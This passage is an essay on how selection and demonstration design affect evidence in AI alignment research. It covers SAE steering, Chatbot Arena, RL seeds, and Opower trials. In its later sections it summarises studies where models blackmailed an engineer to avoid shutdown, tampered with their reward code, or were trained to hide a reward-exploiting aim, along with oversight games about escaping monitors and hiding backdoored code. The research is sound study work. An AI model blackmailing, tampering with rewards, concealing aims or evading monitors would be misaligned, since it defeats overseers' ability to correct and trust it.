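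Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had a similar experience on a wider range of detection tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They wanted the autoencoders to perform better, but promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong simple method to compare with, as they describe in their post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*.

### Replies, and the position in 2026

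Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a detector with few features better at handling new cases. He preferred tests in which a person looks at the features and decides which ones a classifier should ignore. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender, and a researcher could remove the gender features without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than he had thought.

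Another participant in the discussion with Marks argued that the linear probe had an unfair advantage because it learned from examples of the exact concept the researchers had in mind. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an autoencoder that found the model's concept would be more informative about the model even if it did worse on the test. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the change of direction was based on several failures, and that a powerful tool should have produced convincing successes more easily.

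In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the steering results. They labelled features by matching them with tags that users had put on online forum posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features scored close to the figure *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, though still below prompting.

Better labels clearly help, but the claim to have matched LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA was scored on the original, more awkward concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

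Choosing the right feature remains difficult. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined a statistical score for how closely a feature is associated with an answer. The score was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of gently steering with that feature, and it pointed in the wrong direction in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the task. A measure that traces a feature's influence on the answer predicted the effect much better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the results with.

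Researchers are still working on the method. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (November 2026) is one of many works that use examples of the desired behaviour to combine several features into a direction for a particular task. Requiring examples removes some of the method's original appeal, which was that researchers could find a concept and amplify it without collecting examples of it.

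### Comparing the three outcomes

| Method | Property displayed | Property needed | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A system learns hard problems from a program that can only split them up | People can split up real tasks without losing what matters | Partly carried over to books, where a fixed rule did the splitting |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model outperforms the weaker model that supervises it | A strong model learns what people intend on work they cannot check | Carried over to many language tasks, but only weakly to human preferences |
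| Feature steering | Turning up a feature makes a model talk about the matching concept | Researchers can control or detect important behaviour without harming the model, and better than by simpler means | The effect is real, but simpler methods have mostly done better |

The researchers measured these three methods against different things, so the results shouldn't be counted as two partial successes and a disappointment. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues compared their book summaries with human ones, Burns and colleagues compared their student models with a model trained on correct answers, and researchers testing steering compared it with rival methods. Steering would look much better if they had asked only whether it changes what a model writes. Iterated amplification might look worse if someone had compared it with another practical way of supervising book summaries.

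The methods also ran into trouble for different reasons. Book summaries lost information that the toy problems had never contained. Weak-to-strong training did worst on human preferences, and nobody yet has a good explanation for why it did so much better on the language questions. Steering's weakness was already visible in Golden Gate Claude, but only a comparison with prompting showed how much it mattered.

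The limits also took different lengths of time to find. The book summaries came three years after the toy problems, and *AxBench* appeared eight months after Golden Gate Claude. Burns and colleagues reported the poor results on preferences in the same paper as the good ones, because they had tried their method on three kinds of task from the start.

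## How does choosing a demonstration change its value as evidence?

Researchers who can choose which success to show will tend to show one that makes their method look good, even if they are honest. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when somebody chooses which cases we see based on a feature related to the result. A demonstration chosen this way can lose most of its value as evidence that the method works in general, while remaining equally strong evidence that the method can work at all.

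### Where selection enters

Suppose a cook applies for a job at a restaurant and brings one dish for the owner to taste. The dish is excellent, but the owner should consider how the cook chose it.

A cook who chooses what to make presumably chooses something he makes well, and researchers choose which task to try in the same way. They may run a method on ten tasks and write up the one where it worked best. They can get the same effect by running only one task, if they guess correctly that it will suit the method.

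A researcher can train a system several times, keep the best run and show only the best few seconds of it in a video. The video is then evidence of the system's best result, which may not be typical.

If a demonstration had failed, readers might never have seen it, because failed methods are harder to publish and researchers have less reason to write them up.

The owner may also have invited this cook because people in town were talking about his pie and not about the other thirty cooks. Even when every team tries one method on one task and reports the result honestly, outsiders hear mostly about the most striking results, so the results they know about can still be a selected sample.

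Finally, a demonstration can only show results that viewers can recognise as successes. The cook had a similar limit because he travelled by bus. He could bring a pie but not a soufflé, so the owner learns nothing about his soufflés however many pies he brings. People most need alignment methods for work that they cannot judge, and nobody can show a success of that kind on video. For alignment, this limit matters more than the other kinds of selection, because more attempts and fuller reporting cannot remove it.

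### How much the best of ten overstates

Suppose a method's scores on different tasks follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Researchers try it on ten independent tasks and show the best result. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average

50 + 1.54 × 15 = 73

Scores on new tasks will still average 50, so anyone who expects another 73 will typically be 23 points too optimistic. This is the winner's curse, in which the best of several noisy results tends to be better than the next one.

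| Tasks tried | Average best score | Average score on a fresh task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 50 |
| 5 | 67 | 50 |
| 10 | 73 | 50 |
| 20 | 78 | 50 |
| 100 | 88 | 50 |

Most of the inflation in the result comes from the first few attempts. Choosing the better of two tasks adds eight points, while choosing the best of twenty instead of the best of ten adds only five.

It also matters why the scores vary. If they vary by luck, repeating the winning task will show that its high score was luck, because the second attempt will average 50. If the method suits some tasks better than others, the winning task will score well every time, and only trying a different task will show that its score is unusually high. Several groups later taught the simulated robot Hopper to do backflips, so the original result was not luck. But those repetitions don't show whether the backflip was an unusually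 suitable task.

The calculation assumes that the ten scores are independent. Similar tasks tend to go well or badly together, so their scores differ less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten averages about 66. If all ten tasks always give the same score, choosing among them makes no difference.

### What one success says about a method

Readers often want to know whether a method is generally sound, not just what it will score next. Suppose a sound method succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and a narrow one on 20 percent, and we don't know which kind we have.

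If the researchers name one task in advance and the method succeeds, the result favours soundness by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1.

Now suppose the researchers try ten tasks and show us one success. A sound method will almost certainly succeed at least once. A narrow method fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so it succeeds at least once about 89 percent of the time. The same video now favours soundness by only about 1.12 to 1.

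For example, someone might start out thinking the method has a 20 percent chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 4.

- After a success on a task named in advance, the odds become 4.5 to 4, a probability of 53 percent.
- After a success picked from ten attempts, they become 1.12 to 4, a probability of 22 percent.

When someone tests a method ten times and chooses one of the results to show, the viewer learns almost nothing about whether the method is sound, because the useful information was in the other nine results.

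This calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that once we know whether the method is sound or narrow, its result on one task doesn't help us predict its result on another. If the ten tasks are instead such close variants that a method succeeds on all of them or none, the narrow method has only a 20 percent chance of producing any success, and the ratio goes back up to 4.5 to 1. If the ten tasks amount to about three independent ones, the ratio is about 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 34 percent. Ten tricks by the same one-legged robot probably lie somewhere between full independence and all-or-none success. But as the tasks become more alike, a success on one of them becomes weaker evidence about how the method will do on other kinds of tasks.

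### Twenty-seven private chatbots

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, provides a measured example. Visitors type a request, read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the backflip's reward model also used for comparisons of clips.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper proves that the best of two or more noisy scores is on average higher than a single score, which violates an assumption behind the ranking.

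To measure the effect, the researchers secretly submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the website, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, but it supports the researchers' argument, because a company that published only the higher score would be benefiting from chance.

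The two sides also disagree about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. If scores follow a bell curve, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they cannot describe the same family. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

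The disagreement is partly about whether to count differences in real skill between versions. The simulation included them, whereas LMArena was estimating the effect of random variation in votes. Only the part of a score that comes from luck disappears when new people vote. If one version is truly better, choosing it is good engineering, and LMArena reasonably replied that a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

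Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the operator was defending its own product. The operator, LMArena, nevertheless changed its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, a score stayed provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. By April 2026, the organisation, now called Arena, treated every score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary.

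Fresh votes do not help if the version on display differs from the one people can use. In a statement about Llama 4, reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. More votes would have measured that version more accurately without showing how good the ordinary one was.

### The same program, run ten times

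Reinforcement learning involves many random choices, starting with the network's initial settings. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so two runs of the same program with different seeds can produce different results.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the simulated robot Half-Cheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant, as if the groups had used different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will produce larger gaps than others, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often.

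These tests used TRPO, the learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, and Half-Cheetah, the robot they taught to move on one leg. Results seem to have varied less on Hopper, the robot that learned the backflip. In further tests by Henderson and colleagues, the 95 percent range for TRPO's average score was 2,854 to 3,076 on Hopper and 999 to 1,464 on Half-Cheetah. But those robots were learning to move forwards from an ordinary score, and Christiano and colleagues found that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable, so the backflip may have varied more.

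Choosing the best runs was an accepted habit at the time. Henderson and colleagues wrote that it was not uncommon to report only the top few of several runs. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), several well-known code collections included tools for finding the best random seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can also bias their results unknowingly when they select and report seeds.

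Small numbers of runs made this worse. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues examined comparisons based on five runs per task on a set of Atari games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that a useless change to an algorithm would look like an improvement about half the time. We should expect this if researchers compare two averages without checking whether chance could explain the difference. Several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues took the uncertainty into account.

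### The first ten towns

Selection can mislead even when every experiment is large, careful and honestly reported. The clearest evidence comes from trials of reports that the American company Opower sent to households. The reports gave energy-saving tips and compared each household's electricity use with its neighbours'. Electricity companies tested them in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

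Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101. Households in the first ten cut their electricity use by about 1.7 percent, compared with an average of 1.26 percent in the later trials.

Allcott had detailed data on over 500,000 households, so he could adjust for differences such as electric heating and house size. The adjusted predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. For a national programme, that error would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

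The main reason was that the reports worked well in the places that joined early. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies began with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. Opower's founders had approached 50 to 100 companies to find their first ten partners. But hardly anyone chose these places because they expected larger savings, since neither Opower nor its partners knew whether the programme would work at scale.

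The original proof of concept was even less typical. Researchers had hung similar messages on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

Allcott also describes a medical case in which participants were selected for skill. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled, but significantly more patients died at hospitals that had not been in the trials. The backflip demonstration also relied on experts, since the inventors of the method gave all the feedback themselves.

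These results suggest that several demonstrations can share the same bias. Ten good trials did not correct Opower's forecast, because the same factors had influenced the selection of all ten. Ten robot tricks chosen because they were easy to judge would have a similar weakness. Allcott did not conclude that people should abandon experiments, because a trial from elsewhere still predicted the effect in a new place more accurately than local data without a trial.

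### Does a vivid demonstration persuade people more?

Psychologists call information vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture, and they have been testing how well it persuades since the 1970s. A film of a robot doing a backflip is vivid, and many people assume it is more convincing than a table of scores.

The effect of vividness on persuasion was surprisingly hard to establish. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that it was "weak if existent at all". *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) found that vividness often made no difference to people's attitudes, and that when it did, it could either strengthen or weaken a message. One explanation is that a striking picture can distract people from the argument.

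The most useful later review, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), statistically combines 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. It found that vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. The attitude effect means that the average person who received the vivid version ended up more favourable than about 62 percent of those who received the plain one, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect. Without a few extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions, and the 62 percent fell to about 57.

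Even these estimates may be too high, because selection may also have affected this research. Small experiments with large effects were overrepresented, a typical sign that researchers published their successes but not their failures. Blondé and Girandola thought such bias unlikely because a statistical test for it was not significant, but the result was close to the usual threshold, and they had excluded studies that reported no significant effect without giving the averages.

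Vividness therefore probably persuades people a little. Most of the experiments tested health messages or advertisements on students, so they are only weak evidence of how researchers react to a robot video. Two experiments also found that people rated a vivid message as more persuasive even though it did not change their own attitudes more. Critics who think the backflip won over everyone else may be overestimating the effect of vividness in the same way.

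Vividness may matter more for attention than for persuasion. Everyone in these experiments received the message, vivid or dull, but outside the laboratory people choose what to watch and share. A video of a backflip can reach thousands of people who would never open a paper about Atari scores, and it may then represent the whole method in their minds even if it persuades each of them only slightly.

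### How selected were the alignment demonstrations?

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues leaves some kinds of selection open and largely rules out others.

| Kind of selection | Evidence from the 2017 paper |
|---|---|
| Tasks tried | It reports three new behaviours but not how many the researchers tried |
| Run and clip shown | It includes videos, but gives no success rate or number of runs for the backflip |
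| Results published | It reports several failures, including Qbert and the endless rallies in Pong |
| Tasks possible at all | People could judge every task from short clips |

Nobody seems to have published how many behaviours the team tried, which would make a large difference. With the same sound and narrow methods as before, and the same 20 percent starting probability, the probability that the method is sound rises to 96 percent if the researchers tried three behaviours and all three worked. If they tried ten and reported three successes, it rises to 44 percent. If they tried twenty and reported three, it rises to only 24 percent, because a narrow method would produce at least three successes about 79 percent of the time.

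Each behaviour took only about an hour of feedback, so Christiano and colleagues could easily have tried many and left out the failures. But they used the same settings for the new behaviours as for the benchmark tasks, so they did not tune the algorithm until the robot flipped. We cannot assume that there were unreported failures just because there could have been.

This doubt applies much less to the benchmark results. The team used the same seven Atari games that another group had used in 2013, so it could not have chosen them to suit its method. The paper reports results for all seven, and they are mixed, as we would expect from tasks that nobody had selected for success. The team had more choice with the eight robotics tasks, which came from a public collection that also contained harder ones, such as getting a humanoid robot to stand up.

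"AI Safety via Debate" also gives readers enough data to correct for the selection of a result in its digit debate experiment. Its headline figure of 88.9 percent is the highest of four averages, and the paper prints the other three beside it.

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was much more selective, since it showed one feature out of millions. It provided little evidence of how well a typical feature would work, so the weaker results that *AxBench* found across 500 concepts were partly predictable. Because those results came from other models and a different test, we can't attribute the whole drop to the winner's curse.

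### When selection does no harm

Choosing a success from many attempts does not weaken it as proof that something can happen. An impossible task would fail on every attempt, so a real success on the thousandth attempt proves as much as one on the first. Even if many failed somersaults went unreported, the backflip would still prove the same thing.

Even a hand-picked demonstration has to show a real success. A high score can come from luck, but a robot that repeatedly flips and lands upright is unlikely to be doing so by accident.

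Claims about how much human time a technique needs are more vulnerable to selective reporting. If only one backflip run in five had worked, a successful backflip would have taken about five hours of a person's time instead of one. In this case, the conclusion would still hold, because rewarding the robot directly would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. The two methods would have taken similar amounts of time only if the researchers had left out hundreds of failed runs.

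Trying a new method on a favourable task first also makes sense, because a failure there is very informative. In the earlier example, a sound method fails a given task 10 percent of the time and a narrow one fails 80 percent of the time. A single failure on a task named in advance would cut the probability that the method is sound from 20 percent to 3 percent. Researchers can then abandon a bad idea after an afternoon's work instead of a year's. Allcott similarly notes that Opower's partners had good reason to begin with the households most likely to respond.

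The mistake is to conclude that a technique usually works when the evidence shows only that it can. A reader who sees nothing but successes may conclude this even if the researcher never claimed it.

### Successes that nobody could film

Researchers can reduce all the distortions described so far by reporting every attempt or by trying the method on tasks they did not choose. Neither remedy works when the tasks that matter cannot appear in a demonstration.

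Allcott gives two conditions for applying a trial's results elsewhere. People in the trial must respond the same way as people outside it, after adjustment for known differences, and the trial must include some people of every kind in the target population. Opower's early trials failed the first condition, and showcase tasks for preference learning fail the second because they leave out tasks whose results people cannot judge.

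An alignment method might work whether or not people can judge the result, or only when they can. If both kinds of method succeed on 90 percent of tasks like the backflip, a successful backflip is not evidence for one over the other. If we thought there was a 20 percent chance that we had the first kind before the demonstration, we should still think so afterwards, even if the researchers named the task in advance and repeated it a hundred times.

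The 2017 experiments excluded such tasks for practical reasons. The instructions for the contractors who compared robot clips included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and the robots' scores no longer included the invisible force penalty. Both decisions made the experiments fairer, since nobody can teach a robot to avoid something they can't see, but they also removed the part of the problem that would be hardest in real use.

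The digit debate partly avoids this limit because the researchers and readers could see when its judge was wrong. It still required a question whose answer somebody knew.

Picking successes to show is also a problem when people cannot reliably judge the results, because some of the picks will be failures. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, a method succeeds on 50 and only appears to succeed on another 25. A researcher who honestly discards every visible failure will be left with 75 apparent successes, a third of which are failures. A video of OpenAI's robot hand seeming to grasp an object would have passed as a success if nobody had noticed that the hand was empty.

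## Which small experiments say more about harder cases?

A small experiment is good evidence about a harder case if it includes whatever makes the harder case hard. Its size matters much less. AI researchers learned this early from a program that could converse about toy blocks but about little else.

### The program that talked about blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. The program conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and could move these objects with a simulated arm. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes a system that answers questions, carries out commands and accepts new information in normal English. According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a summary of his 1972 article, he believed that researchers could best test elaborate theories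 of language by building a program that really understood it, if only in one small area.

SHRDLU turned phrases into small search programs. Given "a red cube which supports a pyramid", it worked roughly like this:

1. Take an object on the table and check that it is a block.
2. Check that it is red and that its sides are equal.
3. Look for a pyramid resting on it. If there is none, try another object.

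SHRDLU could also resolve an ambiguous sentence by checking where the objects on the table were. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block, or that the block is already in the box. SHRDLU chose the reading that matched the objects' positions.

This worked because SHRDLU had complete information about its world, and every word it used had a definite test. A person could tell it which blocks they owned and then ask questions about them. But the program had no information about buying, lending or stealing, so "own" was only a label on some of the blocks. To discuss a restaurant bill, it would have needed facts about money, hunger and manners, with no obvious end to the list. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a lecture from the University of St Andrews, adds that the program mixed language processing with planning, which made it hard to draw lessons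 that other researchers could use.

Critics at the time gave several explanations for why programs like this did not grow into general ones. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with a survey by James Lighthill, which Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned to help it decide what to fund. Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment in AI on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 different arrangements of towers, and ten blocks in about 59 million. A program that searches through arrangements may therefore do well with three blocks and never finish with ten. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill, a famous expert on fluid dynamics, said he was new to the field, but that doesn't affect these counts.

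The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that more computing power would not help. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people understand any part of everyday life by drawing on the rest of it. A toy world is sealed off, so it is not a small piece of the ordinary world, and researchers could not reach everyday understanding by joining toy worlds together.

Drew McDermott criticised his fellow AI researchers' habits in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND can easily come to believe it understands something. McDermott suggested giving the routine a meaningless name and seeing whether it still seemed impressive. He also complained that researchers rarely documented where their programs broke down, which left the next person with little to build on.

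The objections by Lighthill and Dreyfus suggest asking whether a showcase task contains the difficulty that makes the larger task hard. The blocks world contained some real difficulties of language, such as ambiguous grammar and working out what "it" refers to, and SHRDLU made progress on them. But the blocks world left out the need for open-ended knowledge, which turned out to be the main obstacle. Computers now hold ordinary conversations using language models that learn from enormous amounts of text, rather than versions of SHRDLU extended to more worlds.

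A tiny task can pass this test. In 2017, preference learning produced endless rallies in the video game Pong, which is about as simple as the blocks world. This happened because the reward model had to extrapolate to situations that nobody had judged. The same problem affects language models, so the rallies were a useful warning.

### One failure and one success

OpenAI assumed that the score in the game CoastRunners would reflect the goal of finishing the race. One boat that circled a lagoon for points instead was enough to refute that assumption, but a boat that finished the race would not have shown that scores in general reflect what designers want.

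Failures seem more informative than successes because of the claims they test. A single counterexample refutes any claim that something never happens, and a success can be that counterexample. The backflip, for example, refuted the claim that human feedback always costs too much. Failures are especially important in safety research because so many safety claims take the form "the system never does this", while the claims people want to make for a method take the form "this usually works".

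However, researchers also choose which failures to show, and sometimes stage them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Britain's electricity board also wanted to make an impression on its audience when it crashed a train into a nuclear flask on television, though its purpose was to reassure them.

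A model's failure in a staged scenario can still be a real failure. But the scenario's writer chooses the threat, the motive and the compromising email, so we need to find out which of these choices affected the result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) changed one detail of a related test, in which an AI system could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. If so, such tests still reveal something about the model, but their failure rates are poor estimates of how often it would blackmail someone in real use.

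*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) used a more elaborate setup to test whether a language model would tamper with its reward by changing the program that computes it. The researchers first trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour. They then gave it access to a file whose name plainly identified it as the code for computing its reward. The model very rarely edited the file, and when it did, it often told the user. Without the earlier training, it did not tamper at all.

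Some readers call work of this kind a demo paper. It shows that something can happen in a complicated set-up, and readers have to judge whether the set-up is realistic enough to matter. Most other experiments require less judgement, because controlled experiments have simple set-ups and papers about complicated new systems usually report scores on familiar tests. People tend to find demo papers convincing if they already expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and to dismiss the set-up as artificial if they don't. It is fairer to accept an odd set-up as necessary for studying a problem early, and not to treat the result as a forecast. Read this way, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* refutes the claim that language models never tamper with their rewards, but doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such behaviour.

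Once a failure is easy to produce, we learn little from another example of it. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Other researchers soon produced the effect with other kinds of data. One of them spent an afternoon training a small OpenAI model on 200 harmless answers that all mentioned excrement, partly as a joke about how little it took to produce the effect. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers to other questions, such as advice to mix household cleaning products.

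The experiment with crude answers initially had no control. A member of the team behind the original finding objected that even harmless training data can produce a little misbehaviour on the test questions, and suggested training a second model on the same prompts with ordinary answers. That second model gave fewer harmful answers, which suggests that the crude content had some effect. But the crude answers were also much less like what the model would normally write, so training on them changed the model more, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of the larger change. Betley and colleagues had already found that training on secure code, or on insecure code written for teaching, did not cause the problem. Those negative results help explain the effect in a way that a long list of successful demonstrations would not.

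### Putting the model between amateurs and experts

Scalable oversight is meant for work that people cannot judge unaided, and an experiment on such work seems impossible, because nobody could grade it. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in 2021 that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts, such as medicine. The experiment has two stages:

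1. People without expertise try to get good answers from the model, using whatever oversight method the researchers want to test. They get no help from experts.
2. Experts grade the answers.

The restaurant owner would question an AI adviser about the home-cured ham and decide whether it was safe, and a laboratory would then test the ham. If many owners reached the right decision this way, the method would have helped people supervise a system that knew more than they did.

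Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long stories that they had little time to read, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. They did substantially better than the model alone or people working without it. An existing answer key replaced the experts. Several later debate experiments also fit this pattern, because their judges had not read a story that other people had read.

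In sandwiching, unlike in the backflip task, the person judging can easily be wrong, and experts' grading shows how often they are. But Bowman and colleagues did not train their model on people's verdicts, so nothing pushed it to exploit people's mistakes. The grading will also miss any blind spot that experts share with everybody else. And since the design needs experts, it can only test subjects that somebody already understands. Success there is encouraging for subjects that nobody understands yet, but someone still has to argue that the method will work the same way on them.

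### Planting a fault and sending people to find it

A model may behave well while pursuing an aim that its developers did not intend. To test ways of finding such an aim, researchers need a model whose unintended aim they already know. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* and invited four teams to investigate it.

The researchers started by inventing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and low scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles that described the errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, along with new errors that it read about only during the test. It had evidently learned a general aim of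 getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

The teams did not know any of this. They had about three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Researcher-hours until the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and sparse autoencoders | Found the aim | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data and sparse autoencoders | Found the aim | 31 |
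| 3 | Model and training data | Found the aim | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 without success |

The fourth team's failure makes the other results more meaningful, because it shows that questioning the model did not make the task trivial. The game also gave sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Golden Gate Claude, a more realistic job than making a model talk about a bridge. One researcher used them to find the answer in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search of the training data could have worked instead, but that the autoencoders did better than the search in other cases.

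Planting the fault made it easier to find in one respect, because the made-up articles stated the secret outright. All three successful teams found these articles, which made up only one in 10,000 of the documents they received. A model that picked up a bad aim from ordinary training would probably not come with a written explanation. One team found an article partly because the model that wrote the articles kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza. But the researchers had trained the model under study to keep its secret, which may have made the game unrealistically hard. The hours in the table are also a poor way to rank techniques, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

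A second model showed how much the results depend on details of the setup. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to have the same aim, using a simpler kind of training. They tried to get the model to reveal its secret outside its role as an assistant, either by having it write the user's side of a conversation or by having it complete a description of a strangely behaved assistant. On the first model, these methods had revealed information about the errors in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts, respectively. On the new one, after it was trained to conceal the aim, both almost always failed.

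The new model did contain an autoencoder feature that became active when the model exploited the errors, even though the autoencoder had not been trained on the made-up articles. Nobody knows whether this would have helped an investigator who did not already know the answer, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new game. So there is still only one success, on one planted fault. But unlike with a video of a backflip, other researchers can plant a different fault, or the same fault in a different model, and see which tools still work.

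### Varying the gap between the supervisor and the system

Most experiments on oversight use one supervisor and one system. They can show that supervision worked at that gap in ability, but not whether it gets worse as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested many language models of different abilities against each other in four games. In each game, one player, the Guard, tries to supervise the other, Houdini, which tries to escape supervision.

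They gave each model a rating in each role, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the chance that the Guard wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9 percent chance. The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a measure of general ability. They expected the rating to stay flat for models too weak to play, rise with ability, and flatten again once a model played perfectly. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, they mostly saw straight lines, some rising and some flat.

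The slopes of these lines are more useful than any single result. If ability helps the Guard more than Houdini, supervision should improve as both sides become more capable. Ability helped the Guard more in debate, where more capable judges did better on a set of questions about common misconceptions, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In a game about hiding harmful changes in computer code, ability helped the attackers more, because more capable attackers were more likely to write changes that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

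Engels and colleagues also calculated what might happen if people closed a large gap in stages. A trusted model would supervise a slightly more capable one, which would then supervise the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of five stages had a 90 percent chance, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

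| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a harmful change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks next to the others. The chances of success also fall further as the gap widens.

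These estimates assume that the straight lines continue and that the stages do not affect each other. They also rely on Chatbot Arena scores, which partly reflect which answers visitors like. The Houdini models tried to escape only because a prompt told them to, and writing a story about an escape is very different from escaping. The estimates are therefore not forecasts of whether people will keep control of advanced AI, but other researchers can borrow the practice of testing at several distances and reporting the slope.

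### Testing on something the training did not target

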